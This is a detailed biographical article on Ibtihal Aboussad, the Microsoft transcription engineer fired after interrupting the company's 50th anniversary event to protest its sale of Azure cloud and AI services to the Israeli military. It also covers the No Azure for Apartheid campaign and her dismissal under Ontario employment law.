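# Ibtihal Aboussad: Microsoft engineer and campaigner against the military use of AI

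## Education and engineering work at Microsoft, 2017 to 2024

Ibtihal Aboussad is a Moroccan software engineer who worked on speech-to-text systems at Microsoft. She became widely known on 4 April 2025, when she interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event to protest its sale of AI and cloud services to the Israeli military. Microsoft fired her three days later.

Most press coverage of her earlier life dates from the weeks after that protest, and much of it comes from her own social media profiles. Reporters spell her name in different ways (Abousaad, Abu Al-Saad), so a search under one spelling will miss some of the coverage.

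The Moroccan news site Yabiladi gives the fullest account of her education in *Moroccan calls out Microsoft on AI's role in Gaza*. It reports that she left Morocco in 2017 with a full scholarship to study computer science and psychology at Harvard University, but gives no source for the scholarship. *Microsoft accused of firing engineers for protesting outside 50th anniversary event* (The Independent) and *After Microsoft Firing, Ibtihal Aboussad Calls for Global Product Boycott* (Faouzi, 2025) also describe her as a Harvard graduate, but give neither her subject nor her graduation year. She probably graduated in 2021, because a four-year degree begun in 2017 would have ended then and, by her own dating, she started at Microsoft that autumn. This estimate would be wrong if she had taken a year's leave.

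Aboussad was interested in technology before she went to Harvard. In a Facebook post that Yabiladi found, she traced that interest to 2016, when a US State Department grant took her to TechGirls, an exchange program for teenage girls. She later promoted digital literacy among girls and in poorer communities through the Digital Literacy Project, the Technovation Challenge and a bootcamp named IT-Weekend. She also co-founded Recentibus, a nonprofit that set out to build digital medical records for refugees. Yabiladi does not report how far Recentibus got or whether any refugee ever had a record in its system.

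### The job

Aboussad described her work in an email that she sent to large internal mailing lists on the day of the protest. The technology site Neowin printed the email in *"Microsoft using AI for war and genocide" cried protesting staff*. She wrote that she had been a software engineer in "Microsoft's AI Platform org" for three and a half years and had worked on "transcription scenarios". AI Platform is the engineering organization that builds AI services for Microsoft's other products and for paying customers. She gave the same length of service in *Microsoft Fired Her For Defending Palestine*, a video interview with Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research institute.

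Press reports differ slightly on how long she worked at Microsoft. Faouzi also gives three and a half years, but Middle East Eye's *Inside the campaign to end Microsoft's collaboration with the Israeli army* gives three, as does The Independent, which took the number from her LinkedIn page. Rounding would explain the difference. In her email, she also wrote of the time when she "moved to" AI Platform. She may have come from another team at Microsoft, in which case the three and a half years cover both posts, or she may simply have meant that she joined.

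The Independent reported that Aboussad worked at Microsoft's Canadian headquarters in Toronto, and Yabiladi described a screenshot of her LinkedIn profile that also gave Toronto. A CNBC report on NBC San Diego's site, which drew on documents CNBC had seen, also placed her in Canada. Her legal employer was evidently the Canadian subsidiary, because TechSpot reported that Microsoft Canada dismissed one of the two employees who protested that day and that the other had already resigned. Vaniya Agrawal, an engineer who disrupted a later session of the same event, was the one who had resigned.

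Microsoft's announcements suggest that Aboussad did not work under Mustafa Suleyman, the executive whose speech she interrupted, although she spoke of him as her boss. She told Middle East Eye that she had chosen to address him because "it's my code that he's allowing to be used for crimes", and the article describes him as the head of her department. In March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, responsible for the Copilot assistant and other consumer products. Nadella moved the teams behind Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser into the division, along with a group working on generative AI, but AI Platform stayed where it was. In January 2025 he put AI Platform into another new group, CoreAI, under Jay Parikh.

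If her email names her organization correctly, she did not report to Suleyman in 2024 or afterwards. The LinkedIn screenshot, as Yabiladi describes it, shows her at "Microsoft AI", but people often write their employer's name loosely on LinkedIn, and the newspapers' "AI division" could mean either organization. The email is stronger evidence because it is more specific and she wrote it for colleagues who knew the company's structure. Whether she reported to Suleyman affects only her claim about who was answerable for her code, and he was one of the company's most senior AI executives either way.

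### What Azure and speech-to-text do

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. Businesses and government departments can rent storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centers over the internet, instead of buying and running their own servers, and pay according to use. They can also rent ready-made AI tools for translation, image recognition or transcription. Each customer holds one or more subscriptions, which are accounts with their own bills and permissions. No "Project Azure" exists, although Middle East Eye describes it as an initiative Microsoft set up for Israel. The name may echo Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, which O'Brien (2025) values at $1.2 billion.

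Transcription is one of the older of these rented tools. A customer's program sends the service a recording or live audio and gets back text, usually with a time stamp for each word and sometimes with labels that distinguish the speakers.

In between, the sound goes through several steps. A digital recording is a long string of numbers, each one a measurement of air pressure at an instant: commonly 16,000 a second for clear audio and 8,000 for an ordinary phone line. The software cuts the string into short overlapping slices, each around a fortieth of a second long, and calculates how much energy each slice contains at low, middle and high pitches. Those values go into a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers have set the numbers beforehand by training: they run the network on thousands of hours of speech for which they already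 hold a correct transcript, compare its output with the transcript, and adjust the numbers a little each time so that the correct text becomes more probable. Once trained, the network assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text, and a search procedure looks for the most probable sequence. If X is the audio and W a candidate text, the service is looking for

W* = argmax P(W | X),

that is, the text W with the highest probability given the audio X.

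Engineers judge such a system largely by its word error rate. They count the words that it got wrong (S), left out (D) and wrongly added (I), and divide by the number of words the speaker actually said (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

A ten-word sentence transcribed with one wrong word and one missing word has a word error rate of 2/10, or 20 percent. Much of the daily work on a speech product is lowering this rate in particular conditions, such as a strong accent, a noisy room or a bad phone connection.

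These steps are the same whatever the text is for. A deaf student reading live captions of a lecture and an intelligence analyst reading the transcript of an intercepted call can both use the same trained network. The analyst's audio is likely to be worse, and the speakers have not agreed to be recorded, but neither fact changes the calculation. A better model for phone-quality Arabic would help both a hospital's appointment line in Amman and an eavesdropper. The engineer who improves the model generally cannot tell from the code which customers will benefit.

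The supplier has more information, because it knows whose account is sending the audio even if it does not listen. Restrictions therefore tend to apply to the account and its terms of use rather than to the model. Microsoft took this approach in September 2025, when it disabled particular subscriptions belonging to the Israeli military, including their access to certain storage and AI services (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

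Aboussad's case against her employer rests on this double use. In the version of her email that Neowin published, she quoted an Associated Press report on the Israeli military's use of Azure. An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems had told the agency that the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and audio messages, which it transcribed and translated. The military could then check the results against its own targeting systems. Middle East Eye lists the military's Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyzes communications, among the users of Microsoft's products.

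In the passage Aboussad quoted, the officer says that the military transcribed calls and used Azure, but does not identify the transcription software. An Azure customer can use Microsoft's own speech service, or rent computing power and run its own or someone else's model. Code from a Microsoft speech team would have processed the calls only in the first case, and even then it might have come from a team other than hers. Aboussad wrote as if this were settled, saying that her work "would help spy on and transcribe phone calls". The passage makes that plausible but does not establish it, and she did not name the product her code belonged to. Her broader complaint, that Microsoft sold general AI services to a military that used them for surveillance, does not depend on whether her own code was involved.

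### How she says the company presented the work

She gave at least three similar accounts of her recruitment, all in April 2025. In the email, she wrote that she had been excited to work on AI "for the good of humanity", such as accessibility products and translation services. She told Yaqeen Institute that her AI organization had been marketed as a place that helped people with "productivity and accessibility needs". She told Middle East Eye that, before she joined, Microsoft had pitched the AI team to her as a way to build applications for people with disabilities.

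Aboussad later told Middle East Eye that Microsoft had crafted "a really deceptive image" of itself as the home of innovation for social good, and that "they never market the other side of it". She wrote in the email that nobody had told her the company would sell her work to the Israeli military and government, and that she would not have joined if she had known.

Such a pitch would understandably have appealed to someone who had spent her student years working on digital literacy and refugees' medical records. It is less clear whether it was deceptive, because her recollections are the only evidence of what recruiters told her, and Microsoft did not answer Middle East Eye's request for comment. By her own account the accessibility work was real, and deaf people do rely on captions produced by speech-to-text. She accuses the company of describing the sympathetic uses of a general tool while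 leaving out a customer that many applicants would have objected to. A recruiter might reply that employers don't list their customers at interviews, and that armed forces are ordinary customers for a cloud company of Microsoft's size. That reply would be more convincing if Microsoft had given a straight answer to staff who later asked about the military contracts. Other employees had been asking about them since 2023.

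### No Azure for Apartheid

No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign of current and former Microsoft workers who want the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government. A small group of employees began it in late 2023, in the first months of the war in Gaza. One of them, Hossam Nasr, gave its history in The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025). He and his colleagues had first objected to what he called the company's failure to recognize Palestinians as human beings. When that got them nowhere, they decided to look into Microsoft's actual business with Israel and to put pressure on executives, having given up on appeals to their conscience. Some months of research followed. The formal launch came in May 2024, with four demands:

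1. Microsoft should stop selling Azure cloud and AI services to the Israeli military and government.
2. It should disclose all its ties to the Israeli military, government and arms industry.
3. It should call for a permanent and immediate ceasefire, as more than 1,000 employees had asked in an earlier petition.
4. It should protect employees' freedom of speech and end what the campaign describes as discrimination against Arab, Muslim and Palestinian staff and their allies.

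The first demand covers the Israeli government as well as the armed forces, so a civilian ministry that used Azure for its payroll would lose the service, as would Unit 8200.

Abdo Mohamed, another early organizer, told The New Arab that the campaign had put the petition accompanying the launch on an internal website and circulated short links to it. The same day, he said, somebody reported the links as a "severity one" fault, a category Microsoft reserves for problems affecting several regions at once, and the company took them down. It later closed the website too. Nasr added that the policy Microsoft cited required it to consult a link's owner before removing it, and that when the organizers pointed this out, the company replied that it had since amended the policy. Mohamed said executives left questions unanswered at open staff sessions, even those that colleagues had voted to the top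 of the list.

Nasr said the company also punished him personally by denying him a raise and a bonus, barring him from posting on internal forums, and requiring him to complete 13 training courses in two weeks. All of this is the organizers' account, and the interview includes no response from Microsoft. The details are specific enough that the company could check them against its own records.

In the autumn of 2024 Nasr and Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil on company grounds for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and Microsoft fired them both. The New Arab dates the firings to November and Middle East Eye to October. October looks right, because Nasr says the vigil marked one year since the start of what he calls the genocide, which he dates from October 2023. The New Arab's interviewer said the vigil was held without approval. Nasr said he had meant it as the least confrontational thing the campaign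 could do, and had not expected to be fired for it after a year of much louder criticism.

Aboussad had no known part in these events. According to The New Arab, she did not join the two men until months after their dismissal. In her email of April 2025, she cited the firing of "two employees for simply holding a vigil" as one reason she believed there was no other way left to be heard.

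## Joining the campaign and interrupting the anniversary event, January to April 2025

Aboussad dates her break with Microsoft to the first weeks of 2025, when several news organizations published leaked evidence of how much the Israeli military was buying from the company.

The first reports came out on 23 January, from a joint investigation by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They drew on commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of army units had bought Azure services, including Unit 8200 and Ofek, the air force unit that manages the "target bank", a set of databases of possible airstrike targets. Translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry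 bought in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry also bought a tool for analyzing documents and another for converting speech to text.

The documents did not specify how any unit used these tools. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no internet connection. The reporters thought this made it more likely that the tools were used in combat or intelligence. Two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services to gather intelligence.

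The Associated Press followed in the third week of February with *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which drew on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officials and technology workers. It reported that the military had used transcription and translation heavily since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In the passage that Aboussad later quoted to her colleagues, an intelligence officer described compiling intercepted calls and messages on Azure. A longer version of the article described a three-year contract with the Defense Ministry, begun in 2021 and worth $133 million, and at least 635 military subscriptions, some of them under the name "8200".

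In the longer version, an officer also described an error by translation software. Arabic uses the same word for "payment" and the grip on a grenade launcher. The officer said the software had once confused the two meanings and the person checking the translation had missed it at first, which could have put people who were discussing payments on a target list. The military told the agency that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target, and that analysts work with senior officers to examine targets independently. Microsoft declined to comment, but Fortune reported that in May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence to date that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

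### Her claims about the cloud and her code

In her interview with Yaqeen Institute, days after the protest, Aboussad said that "usage of Microsoft cloud services multiplied by 200" after 7 October. The published figures, including those that Grim and Ahmed (2025), in *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, took from the same leak for the American outlet Drop Site News, are as follows:

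| What the military used | Increase | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 64 times the earlier level | Month before the war to March 2024 | +972 Magazine |
| AI services | Nearly 200 times the earlier level | Before the week leading up to 7 October 2023, to March 2024 | Associated Press |
| Storage | 60 percent | Average of the four months before the war to average of its first six months | +972 Magazine |
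| Storage | More than 155 percent | June 2023 to April 2024 | Grim and Ahmed |
| Storage | Doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | October 2023 to July 2024 | Associated Press |
| Computing on Microsoft's servers | Almost two-thirds | First two months of the war | Associated Press |

Her figure is therefore right only for AI services at their peak in March 2024. If storage had also grown 200-fold, the military would have started the war with less than 0.07 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, whereas a doubling implies about 6.8 petabytes. She probably misspoke, because her email of 4 April had quoted the agency's sentence accurately, including the words "artificial intelligence".

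Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. Neither newsroom published the amounts behind its ratio, so a reader cannot tell how heavy the military's use was before or after the rise. It is also unclear why one found a 64-fold rise and the other a nearly 200-fold rise for the same month. They used slightly different starting points and may have counted different things. Still, every measure in the table rose after the war began, which was her main point.

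The claim about her own code matters more. The January documents list a speech-to-text tool among the AI services that the ministry bought from Microsoft. This makes it less likely that the military used Azure only to run somebody else's transcription software, a possibility that her email alone leaves open. Grim and Ahmed put translation and the OpenAI service at almost 75 percent of total usage, with "speech and voice services" making up the rest. Speech therefore can't have been much more than a quarter, and was probably somewhat less, because +972 Magazine also lists the document tool.

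None of these reports names AI Platform, a speech team or a particular transcription product. The Associated Press noted that the data did not detail which models the military had used, and it mentioned OpenAI's Whisper, which also transcribes Arabic, as a well-known transcription model. The purchase records include a speech-to-text tool, and the intelligence officer described transcribing intercepted calls, but no source says that the military used that tool on those calls.

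The Israeli military quite likely used a product to which Aboussad's organization, AI Platform, contributed. AI Platform built AI services for paying customers, she worked on transcription there, and the military was paying for transcription. Perhaps only Microsoft could say whether any of her own code was used on an intercepted call, but she tended to speak as though press reports had already established that it was. In a 2026 interview with The Real News Network, she said the tools let Israel transcribe and translate "every phone conversation, text message, social media posts from Palestinians". The Associated Press had reported mass surveillance that included calls, texts and audio messages, but not that it captured all of them.

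She made a similar leap in the email, writing that "Microsoft AI" powered the target bank and the Palestinian population registry. +972 Magazine had reported that the system for managing the registry ran on Azure and that the unit in charge of the target bank bought Azure services, but not that Microsoft's AI powered either one.

### Organizing inside the company

The reports affected her strongly because of where she worked. She told The Real News Network that the February report made her realize that no employee in any part of Microsoft could "be silent and claim innocence". She wrote to No Azure for Apartheid that month and told its organizers she was willing to escalate.

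On 24 February 2025, five employees from the campaign stood about 15 feet from Satya Nadella at a staff meeting in Redmond and revealed T-shirts that together spelled "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" According to Fortune (2025), Nadella kept talking and did not acknowledge them. The company removed all five from the meeting. No report identifies Aboussad as one of them.

Middle East Eye reports that Aboussad, Agrawal and other employees spent "the past several months" trying the proper channels. They wrote to management, tried to meet Nadella and sent questions to "Ask me anything" sessions, and she says the company rebuffed or ignored them. If Aboussad first contacted the campaign after the February report, she had at most about six and a half weeks before the protest. She may have written to managers on her own before that. But in the later interview she spoke of a year of things that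 "we've tried", and she had not been in the campaign for a year, so most of the ignored messages were probably other people's. No outlet has published one she wrote, or a reply to one.

Her own best-documented step before the protest was a post she wrote a few weeks earlier in an internal group for Muslim employees. She told Yaqeen Institute that she described the conflict she felt and asked whether others also believed they could not go on contributing to the company. Many people replied privately that they felt the same way but feared for their jobs and careers. Some said they hoped to change things from the inside.

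Aboussad concluded that the feeling was "very widespread". The replies are weak evidence for that, since colleagues who disagreed with her or had no strong view had much less reason to send a private message. She also gave no number. But finding people who shared her discomfort and were afraid to voice it helps to explain why she went on to plan something that everyone in the company would notice.

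### Her reasons and the risks

Aboussad had offered to escalate in February, and she told Yaqeen Institute that the planning and the writing of the emails took place during Ramadan, which began around 1 March. Middle East Eye reports that she and Agrawal decided they had had enough when Israel resumed its bombardment of Gaza in mid-March, but the bombing seems to have strengthened their commitment to a plan that was already under way.

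She gave her fullest account of her motives to Omar Suleiman, the imam who interviewed her for the institute. For months, she said, she had prayed for Gaza and gone to protests at weekends, then spent her working week at a company she believed was contributing to the suffering there. She became tearful as she told him that she dreaded having to confess to God, on the Day of Judgment, that she had been complicit by staying silent in what she called a prestigious, comfortable job. She also relied on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that God replaces whatever a person gives up for his sake with something better, and she kept it among the favorite pictures on her phone.

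Suleiman had asked about her spiritual preparation, which partly explains her emphasis on faith. She gave Middle East Eye a secular explanation, saying that she could not "silently live with" wondering whether her labor was helping to kill Palestinians, and that the protest would have been worth it "even if 10 new people" learned about the contracts and Microsoft retaliated against her. The two explanations are compatible, and she has kept to the religious one. Nashwa's notes to the podcast interview *There Is No Neutral Tech with Ibtihal Aboussad* (2026) open with the line about the Day of Judgment.

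In both explanations she assumes that an engineer shares responsibility for what a customer does with a general tool, at least once the engineer knows about it. Many engineers would reject that, arguing that thousands of people work on such a product, that each of them is replaceable, and that the customer makes the decision to strike. Her answer, as far as she gave one, is that she was not trying to measure her share. She told Suleiman that even an employee with no connection to the technology would have a duty to speak, and that silence can be a form of complicity. On this view, the uncertainty over whose code the military used matters less, although it still bears on whether what she told other people was accurate.

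She told Suleiman that she risked losing her job, being blacklisted for the rest of her career, and having trouble with her visa. She did not say which country's visa she meant; she was a Moroccan citizen who lived in Canada and was about to protest in the United States. The institute's software-generated transcript also records her fear that "IS might come find me", but she almost certainly said ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

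Agrawal had less to lose at Microsoft than Aboussad. Common Dreams' *'Microsoft Powers This Genocide'* reports that she had already given notice and that her last day was to be 11 April. Aboussad had not given notice, and said she knew from the company's record that she might lose her job.

### The protest on 4 April

Employees had to enter a raffle for a place at Microsoft's anniversary event in Redmond. Aboussad entered, and every night until the result came she said istikhara, a prayer in which Muslims ask God for guidance on a decision. When she won a place about a week later, she took it as a sign to go ahead.

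She and other organizers spent several weeks working on what she would say. They did not know how many seconds she would have before security reached her, so they wrote short sentences, some of about six words, each of which would make sense if it were her last. They also found out the room's layout in advance.

On the day of the event, she and Agrawal first sat at the far side of the room, near the equipment, where the people on stage would probably not have heard her. Two or three minutes later, a woman she did not know told her it wasn't a good seat and led her to the front row, beside the stage. Aboussad believed this was God's doing as well.

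Suleyman was presenting new features and the company's long-term plans for AI when Aboussad walked toward him and called out, "Mustafa, shame on you." She said he claimed to care about using AI for good, but "Microsoft sells AI weapons to the Israeli ...". She added that 50,000 people had died and that "Microsoft powers this genocide in our region". Suleyman stopped his talk and replied, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you," according to O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft workers say they’ve been fired after 50th anniversary protest*. Aboussad called him a war profiteer, told him that he and all of Microsoft had blood on their hands, and threw a keffiyeh, the scarf that has become a symbol of support for Palestinians, onto the stage. Security then escorted her out. The company livestreamed the whole exchange.

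Most of this was planned, but Aboussad told Yaqeen Institute that the keffiyeh and the line about blood were unplanned reactions to Suleyman's answer. She said employees kept hearing "I hear you" from the company, and he had just said it to her again.

Aboussad used the phrase "AI weapons", which the press investigations do not support if it means systems that choose or strike targets. The products they describe are storage, computing power, translation, transcription and language models. The Associated Press reported that the military had itself developed Gospel and Lavender, its systems for suggesting targets, and Grim and Ahmed wrote that nobody knew exactly which companies had contributed to Lavender. However, the intelligence officer described cross-checking material from Azure with the targeting systems, and the campaign considers a service that feeds into targeting in this way to be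 part of the weapon. The figure of 50,000 matches the combined total that the health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon had reported.

Agrawal, who did not work on AI, protested later in the program, while Nadella was on stage with his predecessors, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer. She shouted that 50,000 Palestinians in Gaza "have been murdered with Microsoft technology". This attributed every death to Microsoft's products, which went well beyond Aboussad's version and anything the reporters had found. In the transcript included in Democracy Now!'s *Microsoft Worker Fired for Israel Protest*, a security guard repeatedly thanks her and asks a colleague to open the door. Nadella, Gates and Ballmer waited in silence until she had gone, then resumed their conversation. Outside, more than two dozen employees and supporters were rallying.

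Agrawal told Democracy Now! that the campaign had planned the two interruptions together, and that she and Aboussad were only its public faces. Aboussad likewise credits other organizers with much of the preparation.

### The email to colleagues

Soon after security removed her, Aboussad sent a long email to Suleyman, Nadella and other executives, and to internal mailing lists that reached hundreds or thousands of staff. She had written it during Ramadan. The Verge, a technology news site, published the text, and The Daily Star's *Read the email of the fired Microsoft employee* reproduces it in full. The email served the protest's purpose more directly than the shouting did, because she told Yaqeen Institute that the aim had been to reach people inside Microsoft. She had not expected the video to spread around the world.

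She begins by explaining why she interrupted the event. She writes that she saw no other moral choice after learning that her organization was "powering the genocide of my people in Palestine", and that the company had silenced or punished colleagues who raised the matter more quietly. She then describes the war and Microsoft's part in it, quoting the Associated Press on the $133 million contract, the growth in AI use and storage, and the transcription of intercepted calls.

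The section on the war is the less careful of the two. She writes that the International Court of Justice has "concluded that this is a genocide", but the case was still pending. Grim and Ahmed had written in January about what might follow "if the court ultimately rules the war a genocide". She also cites estimates of more than 300,000 dead in Gaza without giving their source, though on stage she had used the much lower official count.

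After describing her own work on transcription, she addresses readers who have nothing to do with the military's cloud. She argues that their work benefits the company and so helps it take on the contract, and that "part of your compensation, no matter how small, is being paid by genocide". She says they will be complicit if they do nothing, whether or not they work on AI.

This principle is much broader than the one she applies to herself. She complains that she helped make a tool that somebody then used to do harm. An accountant in the Xbox division made no such tool and is implicated only by drawing a salary from the same company. Taken strictly, the principle would also cover Microsoft's shareholders and most of its customers, and it would hold the accountant responsible for every other contract the company has. Aboussad doesn't take it that far. Her condition is "if you do nothing",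 so a colleague can answer the charge by speaking up and need not resign.

What she asks of them is accordingly modest:

1. Sign the campaign's petition, "We will not write code that kills", and join the campaign.
2. Reply in the email thread, where the executives are in copy, and urge them to drop the contracts.
3. Keep raising the matter with the senior leadership at every opportunity.
4. Talk to co-workers, many of whom may not know about the contracts.

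She does not ask anyone to strike, quit or interrupt an event. She points out that Microsoft's human rights statement prohibits retaliation against people who raise human rights concerns, to reassure anyone who is nervous.

She closes with two precedents for a change of course: Microsoft's divestment from South Africa under apartheid and its break with AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. Microsoft gave up a minority stake in AnyVision in 2020, though she describes this as dropping contracts. Selling a small investment costs a company much less than turning away a large customer. In her last sentence, she says Microsoft's cloud and AI should stop being "the bombs and bullets of the 21st century", adapting a line that Hossam Nasr had given the Associated Press in February. Agrawal, who sent her own mass email that day, also used the line.

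The easiest thing she had asked of her colleagues was to reply in the thread, but Microsoft shut it down within hours, according to Middle East Eye.

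## Dismissal and public activity since April 2025

Microsoft locked Aboussad out of her work account soon after Friday's protest. No Azure for Apartheid told O'Brien that a human resources representative fired Aboussad on a call on Monday, 7 April, effective immediately.

Microsoft gave its reasons in a letter. In NBC San Diego's *Microsoft terminates jobs of engineers who protested use of AI products* (2025), CNBC quotes the company's conclusion that Aboussad had meant "to gain notoriety and cause maximum disruption to this highly anticipated event". Microsoft wrote that she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager or with Global Employee Relations, but had chosen to disrupt Suleyman's speech. *Microsoft 50th anniversary protesters fired* (Endicott, 2025) reproduces further passages that The Verge had published. In them, Microsoft accuses her of yelling and pointing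 her finger at Suleyman in front of thousands of people, and calls it "concerning" that she had neither apologized nor shown remorse.

One of those passages begins "Earlier today", so Microsoft probably drafted at least part of the letter on the Friday. If the complaint about the missing apology was also written then, she had been given a few hours to apologise, without access to her work email. The complaint was still accurate, as she did not regret the protest and spent the following days defending it.

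Aboussad said employees had already tried the other channels Microsoft pointed to. She told Middle East Eye that staff at the anniversary event were handing out mugs printed with "Speak your mind at Microsoft", but that when employees did speak about how the company used their work, "it's always just retaliation". She wanted to end a contract and tell thousands of colleagues that it existed, which a confidential talk with a manager would not have done.

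On the day of the protest, a company spokesperson said Microsoft gives employees many ways to be heard, as long as they do not disrupt its business. In the letter, Microsoft also objected to what Aboussad said, calling it "hostile, unprovoked, and highly inappropriate accusations". It is unclear whether the company would have fired someone who interrupted the same speech over a minor workplace issue.

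### The legal ground

CNBC reported that the formal ground for the dismissal was "just cause, wilful misconduct, disobedience or wilful neglect of duty". Everything after "just cause" matches the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 288/01* (2001) word for word, presumably because Aboussad was based in Toronto. Ontario employers normally have to give notice before dismissing someone, or pay wages in its place. Under the regulation, they owe neither to an employee guilty of such conduct, provided that it was not trivial and the employer had not condoned it. The regulation has an identically worded exception for severance pay, a separate payment for longer service.

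"Just cause" is a different test, which comes from court decisions and is easier for an employer to meet. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 288/01*, a guide to interpreting the regulation, explains that an employee may still be entitled to statutory notice even if a judge finds just cause for the dismissal. By naming both, Microsoft claimed to meet the stricter test as well.

To meet this standard, the employer has to prove that the employee acted wilfully, which ordinarily means that she intended the result. Canadian Lawyer's *Wilful misconduct* draws on a 2011 Ontario judgment, *Plester v. Polyone Canada*, and sums up the standard as "being bad on purpose". Microsoft's dismissal letter describes her email to executives as "an admission that you deliberately and willfully engaged" in misconduct, although the video already showed that she interrupted the speech on purpose. Microsoft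 probably included the line as evidence for a possible legal dispute.

She would have had an argument in such a dispute. The province's position is that when an employer relies on a broken company rule, the rule must have been clear and the employee must have known, or ought to have known, that breaking it could get her fired. Microsoft's spokesperson had said only that the company asks people who cause a disruption "to relocate", and in February it had removed five protesting employees from a meeting with Nadella. But she knew about the firings over the vigil and had expected to lose her job, so Microsoft would probably have won.

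The ground for her dismissal affected little statutory money. The Government of Ontario's *Termination of employment* lists three weeks' notice or pay as the entitlement after three to four years of service. Severance pay requires at least five years, according to the Government of Ontario's *Severance pay*, so she would not have qualified in any case. Courts can award longer notice than the statutory minimum if the contract allows, but not if the employer had just cause. No legal challenge by Aboussad has come to light.

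In Agrawal's case, the company simply made her resignation effective that Monday.

### The first week

The origin of Aboussad's best-known remarks from those days is uncertain. "They could come after me," she said, but fear of retaliation did not outweigh "the fear of working on technology that bombs innocents". Yabiladi's *Microsoft fires Moroccan engineer Ibtihal Aboussad days after viral Gaza AI protest* attributes the words to an interview with the Spanish news agency EFE, but an earlier Yabiladi article attributed them to an interview posted on Instagram. EFE may have quoted the Instagram video, or the video may have shown her talking to EFE. She seems to have said this before Microsoft fired her, because the earlier article mentions her suspended accounts but not her dismissal.

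Aboussad's suspended accounts included her LinkedIn and Facebook profiles. Supporters demanded their return using the hashtag #JusticeForIbtihal, and *Calls Grow to Reinstate Moroccan Engineer's LinkedIn After Protest Over Gaza Genocide* (Naim, 2025) reported on a petition about the LinkedIn account. Yabiladi gives no reason for either suspension. The LinkedIn suspension looked like a second punishment because Microsoft owns the site, but Facebook belongs to Meta, which was not her employer.

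On Saturday, 5 April, Hamas published a statement praising her "heroic position" and urging workers at other companies to follow her example. The United States and Canada, among others, list Hamas as a terrorist organization. No report suggests that Aboussad sought the praise or had any contact with the group. The statement shows how Hamas wanted to use her protest but is not evidence of her own views.

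The next day, demonstrators marched for Gaza in Rabat, Morocco. A news photograph in Middle East Eye's *How Israel's war in Gaza changed big tech* shows one of them holding a placard with her picture. Al Bawaba's *Microsoft fires employee for linking its AI technology to Israel*, dated 6 April, reports that some social media users called her protest irresponsible and unprofessional. The article also dates her dismissal a day too early.

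Aboussad called for a boycott on 9 April, two days after her dismissal. "Boycott all Microsoft products, whether it's Xbox, Copilot, or Candy Crush," she said in a video reported in Yabiladi's *Moroccan engineer Ibtihal Abousaad urges Microsoft boycott in a new video*. She wanted people to stop paying the company until it adopted "humane principles", and asked employees of similar companies to speak out.

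She was joining a boycott that others had started. Al Bawaba had already reported that pro-Palestinian groups were asking people to cancel their Xbox Game Pass subscriptions, and Middle East Eye reported that the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement, a Palestinian-led campaign for economic pressure on Israel, made Microsoft's games a "priority target" that same week. Games are easy for the public to give up, but they are a small part of Microsoft's revenue, most of which comes from organizations that would find it far harder to leave. Her condition of "humane principles" is also vaguer than the campaign's four demands, so customers following it would not know when to end their boycott.

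Yaqeen Institute published her conversation with Omar Suleiman on the same day. She told him the reaction had surprised her. She said people had written to tell her they had emailed their own teams, and one said they had resigned from Microsoft on the Monday. By June, organizers had heard from more than a dozen workers who wanted to resign or protest, and from several more who had already done so, according to a Guardian article republished by the Wisconsin Muslim Journal. These numbers come from the organizers and are tiny for a company of Microsoft's size, but they are better evidence of her influence than the millions of views, because resigning means giving up a job.

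### From May 2025 to late 2026

Coverage of Aboussad declined quickly after that. Other people led the campaign's best-known later protests. Joe Lopez, a software engineer, shouted at Nadella during the opening speech of Microsoft's Build conference on 19 May 2025 and lost his job, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft fires worker who protested company’s deal with Israeli military* (2025). In August, protesters held a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The Annapurna Express' *Microsoft fires four workers over protests against firm’s ties to Israel* names the employees dismissed after that month's protests as Anna Hattle, Riki Fameli, Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan. Neither article places Aboussad at these events.

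Besides her interview with The Real News Network, she appeared on the podcast *Habibti Please* on 7 July 2026. In the episode notes, the host, Nashwa, describes her as a community organizer who "now organizes with No Azure for Apartheid" and directs listeners to her Instagram account for commentary on Palestine, technology companies and Muslim ethics. The two also discussed the history of anticolonial struggle in North Africa and the dockworkers, some of them Moroccan, who have refused to handle arms shipments to Israel. Her April 2025 interviews had been almost entirely about Microsoft, but by July 2026 she was placing her own protest in a longer history of workers refusing to cooperate.

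Her role in the campaign and how she earns a living are unclear. Suleiman said in April 2025 that she had received job offers from all over the world, but no new employer, award or engineering work has appeared in the coverage. This is weak evidence that she has been inactive, because much organizing consists of private conversations with nervous employees, which she told Suleiman were the purpose of the campaign. Some of her public activity may also be on Instagram or in Arabic and French media that English-language outlets did not pick up.

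### What Microsoft found

Microsoft gave its first substantial answer to the campaign's claims on 15 May 2025. (Middle East Eye wrongly dates this statement to August.) The company said that an internal review and some work by an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It confirmed that it sold Israel's Defense Ministry software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices.

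That last sentence greatly weakens the finding, because a company that cannot see a large part of what a customer does is unlikely to find evidence of harm there.

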